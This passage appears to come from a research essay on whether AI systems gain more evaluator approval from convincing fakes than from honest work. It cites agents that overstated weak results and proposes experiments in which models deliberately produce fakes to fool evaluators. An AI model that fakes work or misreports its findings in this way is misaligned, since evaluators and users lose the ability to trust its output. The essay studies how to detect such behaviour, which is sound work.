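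Their main evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and further computing credits to write its own paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results. They knew their own answers, which the agents could not find on the web.

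The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed research directions much like the authors' own, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They also presented weak negative results as substantial findings. When AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, working on one of the questions with different software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

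The same system was therefore competent at engineering and poor at deciding what the evidence showed, on the same project. The papers didn't look right to the people who knew the question best, who gave them 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity. The AI reviewers that the agents consulted never recommended acceptance either. A hurried client might have been easier to persuade, so the boundary within a domain also depends on who judges the work.

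This test covered two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. It also covered too short a period to show that the gap is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat such tests regularly with newer models, which would show whether it is. Narayanan has since cautioned that the limitations they found could disappear soon.

METR found a similar gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates its measure of the length of task that models can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), that length had been doubling every four months, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's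 staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, so a developer who used these models to judge philosophical work would get a weaker signal than people could provide.

An AI system can still do badly at a task that is easy to check. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. Both kinds of work are technical, and code is usually among the easier things to test. There may be several boundaries within programming alone.

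### Steady progress that looks sudden

A strict pass mark can make gradual improvement look like a threshold. Suppose a task has 14 requirements, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. The chance of meeting all 14 is that probability raised to the power of 14.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average number met | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 7.0 | 0.006% |
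| 80% | 11.2 | 4% |
| 90% | 12.6 | 23% |
| 95% | 13.3 | 49% |
| 99% | 13.9 | 87% |

If only complete successes count, the success rate barely rises while the model goes from meeting half of the requirements to meeting four fifths of them. It then rises sharply, although the last improvements are much smaller.

One researcher found this pattern by asking 12 language models, released over several years, to reproduce an experiment from the 2018 paper that proposed debate. Two debaters disagree about which digit an image shows, and each reveals pixels to persuade a judge that sees only six. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct program and gave each model three attempts. From GPT-3.5 onwards, the models met more and more of the requirements, but almost every attempt failed as a whole until GPT-5. By GPT-5.6, all three attempts succeeded.

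The models in between produced the attempts most likely to mislead a hurried reader. GPT-4 Turbo often left placeholders for the hardest parts of the program. Later, GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote programs that looked mostly correct but contained subtle errors. In one, a missing minus sign made the lying debater cooperate with its opponent instead of competing. These attempts resemble the middle stage of the code example, where a system can make its work look right more often than it can get it right. But the researcher was not testing for faking, and some or all of the errors may have been honest mistakes.

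The experiment also shows that a task can become checkable without new tools. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that the 14 requirements could hardly have separated the better ones from the worse, so training would have had nothing to reinforce. Once models could write partly correct programs, the same requirements helped identify the better attempts. So a task that seems impossible to check may only be too hard for current models.

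This was one task, and most of it was programming. Newer models may also have seen the original paper or other people's versions of the program during training. The researcher could list the requirements because a correct version of the experiment was already known. The bicycle maker deciding whether to sell abroad would have no such list, even if AI systems made better attempts, because nobody knows what the right decision would have to include.

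Evaluations of open-ended research should measure partial progress. METR's count of useful tests would stay at zero even if the models' designs improved from hopeless to nearly usable. Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers scored each paper on several scales, so repeating the evaluation could detect improvement long before an agent wrote an acceptable paper.

### Measurements that would decide the question

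To find the boundaries, researchers could test a series of models, from weak to strong, on tasks with known answers in several domains. Each model would make honest attempts and then write the most convincing fakes it could. The usual evaluators would spend their normal amount of time judging both, without knowing which was which. Researchers could then calculate p, aR, aW and aF for every model and domain, and see where models start to gain more from faking than from honest attempts and where they stop.

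If there is a common threshold, AI systems should start to gain from faking within a narrow range of general capability in most of the domains. If each domain has its own boundary, the boundaries would be widely spaced, and some domains would have an interval or no boundary at all. Researchers would need to decide in advance how narrow the range had to be, keep the evaluators the same, and measure general capability with tests that do not depend on people's votes.

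If the boundaries did cluster, researchers would need further tests to find out why. To test for general persuasive skill, they could train an AI system to persuade readers in one domain and see whether evaluators in other domains accept more of its fakes. To test for a general model of the evaluator, they could ask the system to predict which errors particular evaluators would miss in domains where it had no training in persuasion.

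A test of whether faking spreads between domains must let the model choose between an honest attempt and a fake. If the model starts to fake in a domain where honest attempts still win more approval, the habit has spread from another domain. If it fakes only where faking wins more approval, each domain's own incentives are enough to explain its behaviour.

Small differences in approval take many judgements to detect. Researchers would need about 750 judgements of the middling adviser's fakes and 750 of its honest attempts to have an 80% chance of detecting the seven-point gap between them at the usual 5% significance level. If each judgement took 20 minutes of a lawyer's time, which cost $333 in the study of legal documents, the total would be about $500,000 for one model in one domain. Detecting the gap of about 2.4 points for code would take roughly 11,000 judgements, but a computer can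 run the tests for very little money.
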